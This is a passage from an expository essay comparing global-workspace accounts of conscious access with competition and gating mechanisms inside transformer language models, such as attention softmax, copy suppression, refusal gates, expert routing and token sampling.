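That interpretation is open to question, because people with blindsight can also respond accurately to stimuli they deny seeing. But some split-brain patients could use the left hand to copy simple shapes shown only to the right hemisphere, as well as to point. If speech were the only evidence allowed, content available to everything in one hemisphere would count as inaccessible.

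*The search for invertebrate consciousness* offers a way out of the circle. Researchers can use people's reports to find out which abilities accompany conscious access, then look for those abilities where there are no reports. This method works only if conscious perception makes possible a cluster of abilities, rather than accurate verbal report alone.

Dehaene and colleagues propose several members of such a cluster, including the local-global test. A listener hears short sequences, usually four identical sounds followed by a different one. The brain registers the different sound as a local surprise even in sleep and coma. After many repetitions, the different sound becomes the usual ending, and a sequence of five identical sounds becomes the exception. Recognising that exception requires the listener to represent the pattern of whole sequences, which according to Dehaene and colleagues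 depends on consciousness.

They also propose the exclusion test, in which a person has to avoid the response that a stimulus suggests. For example, a person might see a word and then have to complete its first few letters to make a different word. A word processed unconsciously may still make its own completion more likely, so the person produces the forbidden word. Avoiding it requires using knowledge of the word against its automatic effect, which is closer to the functional meaning of access than naming the word would be.

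Unconscious processes can also work against a prepared response, as when a masked arrow slows the response it suggests. But that slowing is a fixed effect of timing in the motor system, while an instruction to avoid a word is arbitrary and can change between trials. A good exclusion test should therefore vary the instruction, so that no single automatic bias can produce correct answers throughout.

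### The small-network argument

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, argue that for any theory of consciousness, someone can build a tiny network that meets its criteria but that nobody would want to call conscious. If recurrent processing is sufficient, two neurons connected to each other are enough. If the criterion is a loop between perception and action, two neurons modelling a thermostat meet it, with one sensing the temperature and the other switching the heater.

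Their example of winner-take-all competition is closest to the workspace. Three competing neurons connect in both directions with three input neurons, and a seventh neuron sets how closely the input has to match. The network has limited capacity, and its activity can settle on one winner, reinforce the inputs that support it and persist long enough to support learning and working memory. The winner also reaches every input neuron, so a loose definition of global broadcast, which requires the winner to reach every other part of the system, would count this network of seven neurons as a global workspace.

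Herzog and colleagues also reject several obvious fixes. A small network could meet a requirement for attention with just one extra input from another small group of cells. Requiring more neurons doesn't help, because a line of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, has no obvious advantage over a line of three. They also describe a network that meets one well-known measure of complexity with only nine neurons, arranged in three groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between them.

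The best reply is that conscious access, in the functional sense, requires varied processes that can put the same content to different uses, and this takes more structure than a ring of neurons. The seven-neuron network has three possible winners, so its content is at most 1.6 bits, and its recipients all do the same kind of job. None of them can use the winner in a report, an inference or a plan.

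This reply is incomplete because it doesn't specify how many recipients or uses access requires. A small computer program that passes a few messages between simple modules could just meet the criteria. One could say that it has a minimal form of access, much as a thermostat has a minimal form of control. That is easier to accept for access, which is a functional notion, than for subjective experience, so the argument remains a serious problem for anyone who thinks the same criteria are sufficient for experience. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, have since argued for general standards that such theories should meet.

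The argument is weaker against comparisons within one brain. Herzog and colleagues accept that attention, recurrence and complexity may be necessary parts of a sufficient condition. If we find that reported contents reach many different processes and release signals do not, we learn something about how the two kinds of selection differ, even if a toy network could reproduce the difference.

### Action selection in two workspace models

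Two computer models show that a workspace can coexist with a separate selector of actions, and that the two can also be intertwined. LIDA, a model developed by Stan Franklin's group as the successor to IDA, keeps them apart. Madl, Baars and Franklin (2011), in *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle*, divide its operation into repeated cycles:

1. The system recognises a stimulus and combines it with memories in preconscious buffers.
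2. Small programs called attention codelets look for anything new, relevant or urgent. They form coalitions with the information they find, and the coalitions compete.
3. The winning coalition enters the global workspace, which broadcasts its content to the rest of the system.
4. Stored patterns of behaviour that fit the content become active, and an action-selection module chooses one.
5. The system carries out the chosen behaviour. A monitoring codelet checks the result and can bring a failure to consciousness.

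Each LIDA cycle contains two competitions, each with a single winner. The first selects a content, which is broadcast to the whole system, and the second selects a behaviour, which the system executes. Counting winners could not tell them apart, although only the first concerns access. The broadcast content also determines what the system learns, including new behaviours. This fits people's repeated failure to learn the value of symbols they cannot see.

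Madl and colleagues also propose a timetable for humans. Perception takes 80 to 100 milliseconds, the conscious broadcast begins 200 to 280 milliseconds after the stimulus, and choosing an action takes another 60 to 110. They assign the choice to frontal, striatal and cerebellar regions. The timetable partly assumes that the broadcast comes before the choice, so it is not independent evidence for that order. For example, one experiment found that magnetic stimulation of a frontal motor area disrupted the choice of hand between 180 and 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. Madl and colleagues estimated how long the choice took by subtracting the time before the broadcast, because they reasoned that a conscious decision requires awareness of the stimulus. Responses to masked arrows show that preparing an action does not always have to wait for conscious access.

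Shanahan's model places the basal ganglia inside the workspace loop. The model controls a simulated robot that can see one coloured cylinder at a time and turn left, turn right or move forward. One loop runs from vision to movement and back through the world. A second runs entirely inside the system, which uses it to rehearse actions before performing them. A component modelled on the basal ganglia does the selecting in both loops.

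In one run, the robot sees a green cylinder. Its motor areas activate the command to turn right and, less strongly, the command to turn left. The model's basal ganglia select the right turn but hold it back because its salience is below the threshold for action. The image of the green cylinder enters the workspace and spreads to the association areas. One of these areas has learned to associate turning right with a red cylinder, and an image of the red cylinder enters the workspace next. A component modelled on the amygdala assigns red a negative value, which lowers the salience of turning right. The system then rehearses the left turn, and an image of a blue cylinder, which has a positive value, enters the workspace. The salience of turning left rises above the threshold, and the robot turns left on the twenty-third update of its network.

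Shanahan had taught the robot these associations beforehand, so the run shows that the design works, but not that brains use it. It also clarifies what the criterion has to distinguish, because the same kind of selector appears in both loops. In one loop it releases a movement, which goes to the wheels, while in the other it selects among the association areas, and the winner's pattern goes to the workspace and from there to all of them. Shanahan treats only the patterns that the workspace successfully broadcasts as conscious, and everything else in the system, including the selection itself, as unconscious.

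He also identifies separate brain circuits that might perform the two jobs, one connecting sensory and motor cortex with the putamen and the other connecting association cortex with the caudate nucleus. If he is right, only the movement circuit is a clean contrast case, because the other would help to choose what becomes accessible, as in the proposals of Trapp and colleagues and of O'Reilly and Frank. A competition's location in the basal ganglia is therefore not enough to exclude it from the workspace, and researchers have to trace where the winner goes.

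### Theories that put consciousness elsewhere

Some theories would classify the contrast cases differently. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious and that experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. On his theory, this can happen within the visual system, without a global workspace, and spreading the signals widely through the brain adds access to an experience that already exists. A local competition might then involve conscious experience even if the person could never report its winner.

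Some evidence supports giving feedback a special role. In 1998, Lamme and colleagues reported that V1 cells in anaesthetised monkeys kept their basic preferences but lost a late response that, in awake animals, distinguishes a figure from its background. Feedback from later areas probably produces that response. This would help Lamme exclude the surround suppression that survives anaesthesia, if most of it does not depend on such feedback. But his theory needs to specify which recurrent circuits count, since even in the horseshoe crab's eye, neighbouring units affect one another's activity. According to Herzog and colleagues, Lamme accepts that even a very small recurrent network has a tiny degree of consciousness. They reply that it is then unclear what happens when two such networks join, and why a brain with countless recurrent circuits has a unified experience.

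If Lamme is right, the features in the table still distinguish contents a person can access from those they cannot, but not conscious contents from unconscious ones. The contrast cases should therefore not be used as evidence about experience until we know whether his theory is correct.

Björn Merker posed a more direct challenge in 2007, when he argued that the upper brainstem can support consciousness without a cortex. In his account, it combines information about possible targets, possible actions and the animal's needs so that the animal can decide what to do next. Merker cited animals that still behave purposefully after losing their cortex, and children born with almost no cortex who smile, show preferences and respond to familiar people. These cases are similar to rats without a cortex, which look like the best examples of selection without access.

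Merker's evidence makes it unsafe to assume that animals without a cortex have no experience. It does not establish that they have conscious access, because salience alone can select purposeful behaviour, and it is difficult to find out whether these animals can put one content to several new uses. The children Merker describes usually keep some cortical tissue, and people who know them well may read more into their expressions than a blinded observer would. Workspace theorists can still use these cases as evidence about access, but they should test for access instead of inferring its absence from the missing cortex.

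The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella also ties consciousness to action. In 2005 he proposed that conscious states let systems with conflicting demands on the skeletal muscles influence one another. Someone holding her breath underwater feels the urge to inhale, because inhaling and holding the breath need the same muscles. People don't feel their pupils adjust to light, which involves no such conflict. In a later version of the theory, consciousness presents contents to the systems that select an action but does not select the action.

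Morsella's account is compatible with much of workspace theory, since contents that many action systems can use are a kind of broadcast. It differs on why the contents have to share a limited resource. The attentional blink is hard to explain by conflict over muscles, because it occurs even when people do nothing with the first target. Masked arrows are also hard to explain, since they can create a conflict between two hand responses without the person seeing what caused it, though Morsella could answer that the person may still feel the conflict. Franz builds a theory of attention on the basal ganglia without identifying any of its levels as conscious or unconscious, so a theory can give action a central role without adopting Morsella's further claim about consciousness.

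### The tests that remain

The tests below are for conscious access and would not settle whether a system has any experience. The release of a movement by the basal ganglia fails the first test, and surround suppression fails the first two.

| Test | Support |
|---|---|
| Many processes of different kinds can obtain enough information to identify the winner and use it. | Good. It separates the winner's content from both a release signal and a purely local result, but there is no agreed minimum number of processes. |
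| Contents that share no local circuit or muscles still delay or exclude one another. | Fairly good in people. The choice of a response may explain part of the effect when both tasks need one. |
| The system can use a content to avoid the response that the content automatically prompts, under instructions that change. | Moderate. It does not depend on a spoken description, but automatic inhibition can mimic it if the instruction stays the same. |
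| The winner helps to determine which content from a different process enters next. | Limited. Models rely on it, but few experiments isolate it from ordinary attention. |
| The system can use a content after a gap, as in trace conditioning. | Disputed. There are reports of trace conditioning with masked stimuli and under anaesthesia. |
| Entry is all-or-none. | Mixed. It often accompanies access, but local circuits can produce it and the Cogitate experiment did not find it where predicted. |

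## Competition and gating circuits inside transformers

In some transformer mechanisms, one signal weakens others, much as inhibition does in the cortex. In others, the model holds an output back until another signal releases it, as the basal ganglia do with actions. Researchers worked out the best-understood circuits between 2022 and 2024, mostly in GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Work from 2025 and 2026 has added examples from newer models and tested some claims more strictly.

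| Mechanism | What competes | What decides | What receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax in an attention head | Token positions | The head's relevance scores | The residual stream at one position |
| Layer normalization | Directions within one vector | The overall size of the vector | The next attention or feedforward block |
| Copy suppression | Possible next tokens | How strongly the model predicts a token that already appeared | Mostly the output scores |
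| Inhibition of a repeated name | Names in a sentence | A signal that marks the repetition | Heads that copy a name to the output |
| Stored fact against prompt | Two answers to one question | A few late attention heads | The output scores |
| Default refusal | Declining and answering | Whether the name is familiar | Circuits that begin the reply |
| Learned memory gate | Items seen earlier | A "store" or "ignore" label and a matching address | One comparison |
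| Expert routing | Blocks of computation | A router's scores | The chosen blocks |
| Next-token sampling | Every token in the vocabulary | A weighted random draw | Every layer at every later step |

### Softmax and layer normalization

An attention head divides a fixed amount of weight among the positions it can read. If *s*ᵢ is its score for position *i*, the weight on that position is

*a*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ)

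For scores of 4 and 2, e⁴ is 54.6 and e² is 7.4. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

| Scores | Weights |
|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| 104, 102 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| 8, 4 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| 4, 2, 4 | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 |

Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Doubling both scores widens the difference and brings the result close to winner-take-all. Training sets the size of the scores, so a head can do anything from averaging many positions to copying a single one. In the last row, a new competing position takes almost half of the first position's weight, although the first position's score is still 4. A V1 neuron's response weakens in a similar way when a grating expands into its surround.

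Unlike softmax, the equation for normalization in neurons contains a constant, σ, which lets a whole group stay quiet when all its inputs are weak. With σ = 1 and *n* = 2, drives of 0.1 and 0.05 produce responses of about 0.01 and 0.002. Softmax turns scores of 0.1 and 0.05 into weights of 0.51 and 0.49, because the weights have to add up to one even if no position is relevant. Softmax is also computed in a single step, with no loop in which an established winner could hold off a stronger newcomer, as a content in the simulated workspace can.

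Token positions compete for an attention head's weight, and this contest happens separately for every head at every position. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a 21-token prompt involves 3,024 contests in one forward pass. If one head puts all its weight on a verb, the other 143 can still read a name. Each head adds a weighted mixture of what it read to the residual stream at one position, and later layers can use that output there or copy it to later positions. The result of an attention contest can therefore travel further than surround suppression does, but unrelated contents do not exclude each other.

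*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026), a preprint, scores GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models on six signs of a workspace. It treats the residual stream as a possible workspace and attention as soft, distributed selection, with no separate mechanism that suppresses the losers. It rates the evidence for selection as partial and the evidence for a capacity limit as weak. These ratings are inferred from the general transformer design, not from experiments on the models.

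Layer normalization rescales the vector at each position to a standard size before the next block receives it. Suppose a vector has a strength of 3 in a direction that represents French and 4 in a direction, at right angles to it, that represents a person's name. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to a length of 1 leaves 0.6 for French and 0.8 for the name. If the name's strength rises to 12, the length becomes 12.4, and the next block receives only 0.24 for French, although French's strength before rescaling is still 3.

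Layer normalization divides all the directions at a position by the same number, whatever they represent, so a direction for a language and a direction for a name weaken each other. This makes it closer to workspace competition than softmax is. But the rescaling keeps the ratio between any two directions the same, so it doesn't select one over another. The unscaled vector also stays in the residual stream, and a vector with thousands of dimensions can represent many things at once.

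### Heads that suppress

In GPT-2 small, one head in the eleventh of the 12 layers mainly lowers the score of a token that the model is about to repeat. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe how it works on the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers raise the score of "love" as the next token, because it has just appeared.
2. The head's query matches whatever token the model currently predicts, so the head puts a large weight on the earlier "love".
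3. The head adds a vector that lowers the score of "love" in the output, which leaves more of the probability for "war".

If "love" and "war" were the only candidates, with scores of 5 and 4, softmax would give them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the head lowered the score of "love" by 2, the two probabilities would swap. The probability of "war" would rise only because the probabilities must add up to one, since the head doesn't change the score of "war".

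The evidence for this account comes from the head's weights and from its behaviour on ordinary web text. For 96 per cent of the vocabulary, the head gave its highest score to the token the model was predicting. When the researchers kept only the suppression mechanism and replaced the rest of the head's output with averages, they preserved 77 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Most of the head's influence reaches the output directly, not through other heads.

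Copy suppression resembles lateral inhibition, but it acts on a token because that token is itself strongly predicted, whereas in lateral inhibition neurons suppress their neighbours. It is more like adaptation in binocular rivalry, which also weakens whichever candidate is ahead. Copy suppression can also make researchers underestimate the effect of disabling heads that copy a token. With those heads disabled, the suppressing head has nothing left to suppress and becomes inactive, which offsets part of the damage. In one task, this accounted for 39 per cent of the model's recovery.

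*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. At the end of the sentence, four inhibition heads use this information to change the queries of later heads, called name movers, so that they give less weight to "John". The name movers then copy the name with the most weight, usually "Mary", to the output. The model preferred the correct name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences.

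Wang and colleagues tested the role of the inhibition heads by replacing the heads' signal to the name movers with one from sentences containing three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". The inhibition heads' influence resembles biased competition in the visual cortex, where an outside signal changes which candidate wins. Their signal changes only the name movers' queries and not the representation of "John", so any other head can still read the name.

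The circuit also applies a fixed rule. When the researchers added a middle sentence about Mary's good day, so that both names occurred twice, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent for the ordinary sentences. It seems to have relied on which name was repeated instead of working out who was giving and who was receiving. A good exclusion test, in which the instruction varies and a person must avoid the response that a stimulus prompts, would expose a rule like this.

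The account of the circuit is incomplete. The circuit's 26 heads reproduce 87 per cent of the model's average preference for the correct name, but the team found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. When they disabled all the name movers, backup heads took over and the preference fell by only 5 per cent. They also did not intervene on the layer normalization or the feedforward networks.

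*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on prompts that contradict a fact the model has stored. The prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and used only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. The answer from the prompt prevailed over the stored fact in 96 per cent of 10,000 cases in GPT-2 small, and in about 70 per cent in Pythia-6.9B, which has about 60 times as many parameters.

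The scores of both answers rise together through the layers of GPT-2 small, from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end, and the answer from the prompt starts to pull ahead after the fifth layer. This gradual divergence is unlike the sudden split between seen and missed stimuli in people. Most of the support for the fact comes from two heads, one of which is the copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues studied. Both put most of their weight on "Google" and lower its score, so they help the fact mainly by weakening the competing answer.

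Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention weight that these two heads put on the false answer by five, which made the heads suppress it more strongly. The fact now won in half of the cases. Changing three attention weights in Pythia gave the same result. The change is artificial because they made it after the softmax, so the weights in those heads no longer added up to one, but it shows that a very small part of the network can change the outcome of this competition.

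The false answer has an advantage in these prompts because the second sentence repeats, word for word, the opening of the first, so the model can produce that answer by simple copying. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a reproduction study, therefore examines how changing the structure of the second sentence affects the model's tendency to repeat the claim. Until researchers have traced the same competition in more natural text, it is safer to treat it as one between copying and recall than as a general way of settling disagreements between sources.

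All three circuits deliver their results to the output at the last position through heads in the final layers, so little of the network is left to use the winner in other ways during that forward pass. The circuits therefore don't meet the requirement that many kinds of processes can obtain the winner's content, although the name or the company is actual content, not just a release signal.

### A default refusal and what releases it

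Chat models often decline to answer questions about people they have no information on. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced part of the cause in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, by studying features, which are patterns of activity that tend to occur with a recognisable concept. Any question in chat format activated features associated with being unable to answer, and familiar names inhibited those features.

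When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognize the name and declined to answer. For Michael Jordan, the familiar-name features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers artificially strengthened the familiar-name features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. It also guessed, choosing pickleball, when the question was not in the chat format, so the default refusal seems to come from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

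The arrangement resembles disinhibition in the basal ganglia. Declining and answering compete, and familiarity determines which the model does. The content of the answer comes from elsewhere, as the details of a bite did in the rats whose output neurons researchers had silenced. When researchers asked the model for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the familiar-name features, although the model did not have the right answer available.

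The researchers also reported problems with this account. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and they generally needed interventions much stronger than the features' natural activity. Interventions that strong can change behaviour through routes the model does not normally use.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied this problem in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using two features that Javier Ferrando and colleagues had linked to known and unknown names. When Che and Li pushed the unknown-name feature far beyond its usual values, the model declined 79 per cent of questions about unknown names, up from 33 per cent. When they instead set the feature to a value near the top of its natural range at the last token of the name, the share declined rose by only 1.5 percentage points,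 which is consistent with no effect.

They next swapped natural values between matched questions. Copying a value from a question about an unknown name into one about a known name tests whether that value is enough to make the model decline. Copying in the other direction tests whether the model depends on the value when it declines. They also did this in Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with an overall direction, computed as the average difference between known and unknown names. The table gives each effect as a share of the natural difference between the two kinds of question.

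| What the researchers swapped | Effect of adding the "unknown" value | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Overall direction, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Overall direction, Llama | 89% | 7% |

None of the four effects for the single features differed reliably from zero. The weak results are not due to an insensitive method, because in a much smaller model the same kind of swap on a set of 147 features that control whether a verb is singular or plural produced about 95 per cent of the natural effect in both directions.

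The direction in Llama was almost sufficient to produce refusals, but removing it barely reduced them. Several signals may sustain refusal, so that removing one leaves the others in place, or later layers may compensate, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. The swaps also affected only one token, and the familiarity signal may be spread over several. These results make it doubtful that a single feature works as the gate in Gemma, but they are compatible with a gate that many features share. They do not test the circuit in Claude.

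Other work suggests that the default refusal comes from particular training, not from the transformer design. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about names and found that one group often declined and another always produced a confident biography. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained a Llama model to decline questions that had led it to one kind of false answer. The model then declined 82 per cent of new questions of that kind, but only 28 per cent of those that led to a second kind of false answer, in which its internal states were specific to the subject of the question. The study concludes that the model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. This fits the Karpathy case, in which the model answered incorrectly because the name was familiar.

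The refusal gate fails as a candidate for workspace competition for the same reason as the output of the basal ganglia. A signal that a name is familiar carries at most one bit, so no circuit could work out from it alone that the name belongs to a basketball player. Other features carry the player's identity, and the gate does not transmit them. The signal might have other uses, such as helping the model report how sure it is, but Che and Li mainly measured whether the model declined.

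### Gates that transformers learn

The proposal that the basal ganglia control entry to working memory has a close parallel in a network trained on a memory task. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two layers, two attention heads per layer and no feedforward networks. The network had to track two registers, each holding one symbol. At every step it received an instruction to store or ignore, a register name and a new symbol, and it had to judge whether the new symbol matched the one in that register. If the instruction was "store", the new symbol then replaced the old one.

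The network they analysed answered every test question correctly. Its first layer gathered the parts of each step into one vector. In the second layer, steps marked "store" received 86.8 per cent of the attention, and steps marked "ignore" received 0.4 per cent. The researchers compare this to an input gate, which controls what enters memory. The query from the current step then picked out the matching register. They compare this to an output gate, which controls what is retrieved.

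To check that the network depended on these signals, they changed "store" to "ignore" only in a step's key, the part of its representation that attention uses to find it. Attention moved away from that step every time. When they instead changed the register in the current query, attention moved to the item stored under the other register, and the answer changed accordingly.

The researchers retrained the network 20 times from different random starting points. Five versions answered every question correctly, and three of those quickly learned to respond perfectly to the changes in keys and queries. The other 15 answered between 94 and 99.99 per cent of questions correctly, but many responded poorly to the same changes, with scores as low as 49 per cent. Those versions had probably found another strategy, so a good score on a memory task does not show that a network uses a gate.

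The learned gate also differs from the one proposed in the brain, which would keep a new item out of the prefrontal cortex when closed. In the transformer, an ignored symbol stays at its position in the sequence, with a label that makes later queries pass over it. Because the network has no need to discard anything, items compete only to be read. Traylor and colleagues acknowledge that this makes transformers poor models of human memory limits.

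The second-layer heads receive the winning symbol and use it to make one kind of judgement. The network therefore holds the symbol across a gap, but there is no evidence that different processes can use it. The network also has only four heads and was trained only on this task, so it doesn't show whether large language models use the same gate for ordinary text.

Designers have built a selector into many current models. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have several feedforward networks, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* gives DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. If a router scores four experts at 3, 2, 0 and −1 and runs only the top two, one common design applies softmax to those two scores and weights the experts' outputs by 0.73 and 0.27.

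Expert routing has several features that people associate with a workspace. Few candidates can win, the cut-off is sharp and the losers have no influence on that step. But the competitors are computations, and the token's vector is the same whichever experts process it. The vector also stays in the residual stream, so the token loses nothing when the router passes over an expert. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* argues that routing selects computation rather than content. It resembles the basal ganglia's release of one action channel, except that the router chooses again for every token in every layer that has experts, so there is no single contest for the whole model.

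### Next-token sampling

Sampling is much harder to exclude. At the end of each forward pass, the program draws one token from the output distribution or takes the most probable one. GPT-2 has about 50,000 candidate tokens. The chosen token becomes part of the text, and every attention head in every layer can read it at every later step.

Sampling the next token selects one winner for the whole system. The losing tokens do not appear in the text at that step, however narrowly they lost. Tokens of every kind compete, so choosing a number excludes verbs as completely as it excludes other numbers. If all 50,000 tokens were equally likely, the sampled token would carry 15.6 bits, all available to every later process. Real samples carry much less, though still some, because a few tokens usually have most of the probability. The chosen token also affects the next selection, since a story that continues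 with "Paris" will develop differently from one that continues with "Lyon".

A good reason to exclude sampling is that it admits one token at a time but does not feed a small store. After 1,000 draws the text contains 1,000 more tokens, and the model can still read all of them, up to its maximum input length. In the brain's workspace, a new content has to displace the old one or wait for it to fade. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* accordingly does not count merely re-reading a long history as evidence that a system maintains and updates a workspace. The randomness of sampling is not a good reason to exclude it, because noise also decides whether a faint stimulus ignites the network in simulations of conscious access.

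Sampling one token does not erase the model's representations of the others. If the middle layers represented both "Paris" and "Lyon" before sampling, those representations remain at that position, and attention heads at later positions can read them whichever token the program sampled. The exception is the last layer's output, which no later attention layer reads. Each step therefore passes information to the next through both the sampled token and the internal states, and the internal states can carry much more.

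Sampling cannot be the only way for a content to become useful to a model, because a content can guide the model's choices before it appears in any token. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of the dangerous condition preeclampsia. Features for preeclampsia were active although the word had not appeared in the text, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested a symptom of a different illness.

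In another of their examples, by contrast, the model first combined the information in its output. They gave it a phrase whose initial letters spelled "bomb" and asked it to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Separate circuits promoted the individual letters, and the researchers found no sign that the model had combined them into the idea of a bomb before it wrote the word. The written word was then available to every attention head, but the relevant circuits did not use it at once. The features for harmful requests became strongly active only after the model had begun to restate the request in its own words, and it refused a sentence later.

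If a model can use a word only after writing it, the model resembles Block's blindsight patient, who had to hear his own guess before he could reason from it. Block did not count this as access. If the word was already available for other uses before it was sampled, sampling did not make it accessible. In neither case does sampling look like the moment a word enters a workspace, although in the first case writing the word does make its content more widely available.

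Many current models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and a defender of sampling could argue that people also think by talking to themselves. A model can put an intermediate result into this text and then use it in a calculation, a plan and a final report. This is evidence that text can serve as a shared store, and Dehaene and Naccache accept that generating and re-reading tokens creates a loop. But most draws only choose how to continue a sentence, and tokens such as "the" are constantly chosen without anything important gaining influence over the system. Tokens compete for the next position in the text because only one can fill it, much as muscles limit a speaker to one word at a time.

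Some developers make the contents themselves compete. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* reviews five systems and designs that build a workspace around language models. In one of them, CogniPair, separate modules for emotion, memory, planning, social norms and goals each estimate how salient their output is. The system resolves conflicts between them and puts the selected output, which is a judgement or a plan rather than the next word, into the prompt for the next step, so that it affects both the reply and the memory. The preprint rates CogniPair strongly on all six of its workspace markers, but it also warns that the designers had global workspace theory in mind, so these systems cannot show that language models develop a workspace by themselves.

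An experiment could separate the effects of the written text from those of the internal states in an ordinary model. Researchers would replace the sampled token while leaving the earlier internal states unchanged, or keep the token and change the states. They would then test several uses of the content, such as reporting it, drawing an inference from it and following an instruction to avoid a word. If all of these followed the token, the written text would be the better candidate for a shared store. If they followed the internal states, the relevant competition would take place before sampling.
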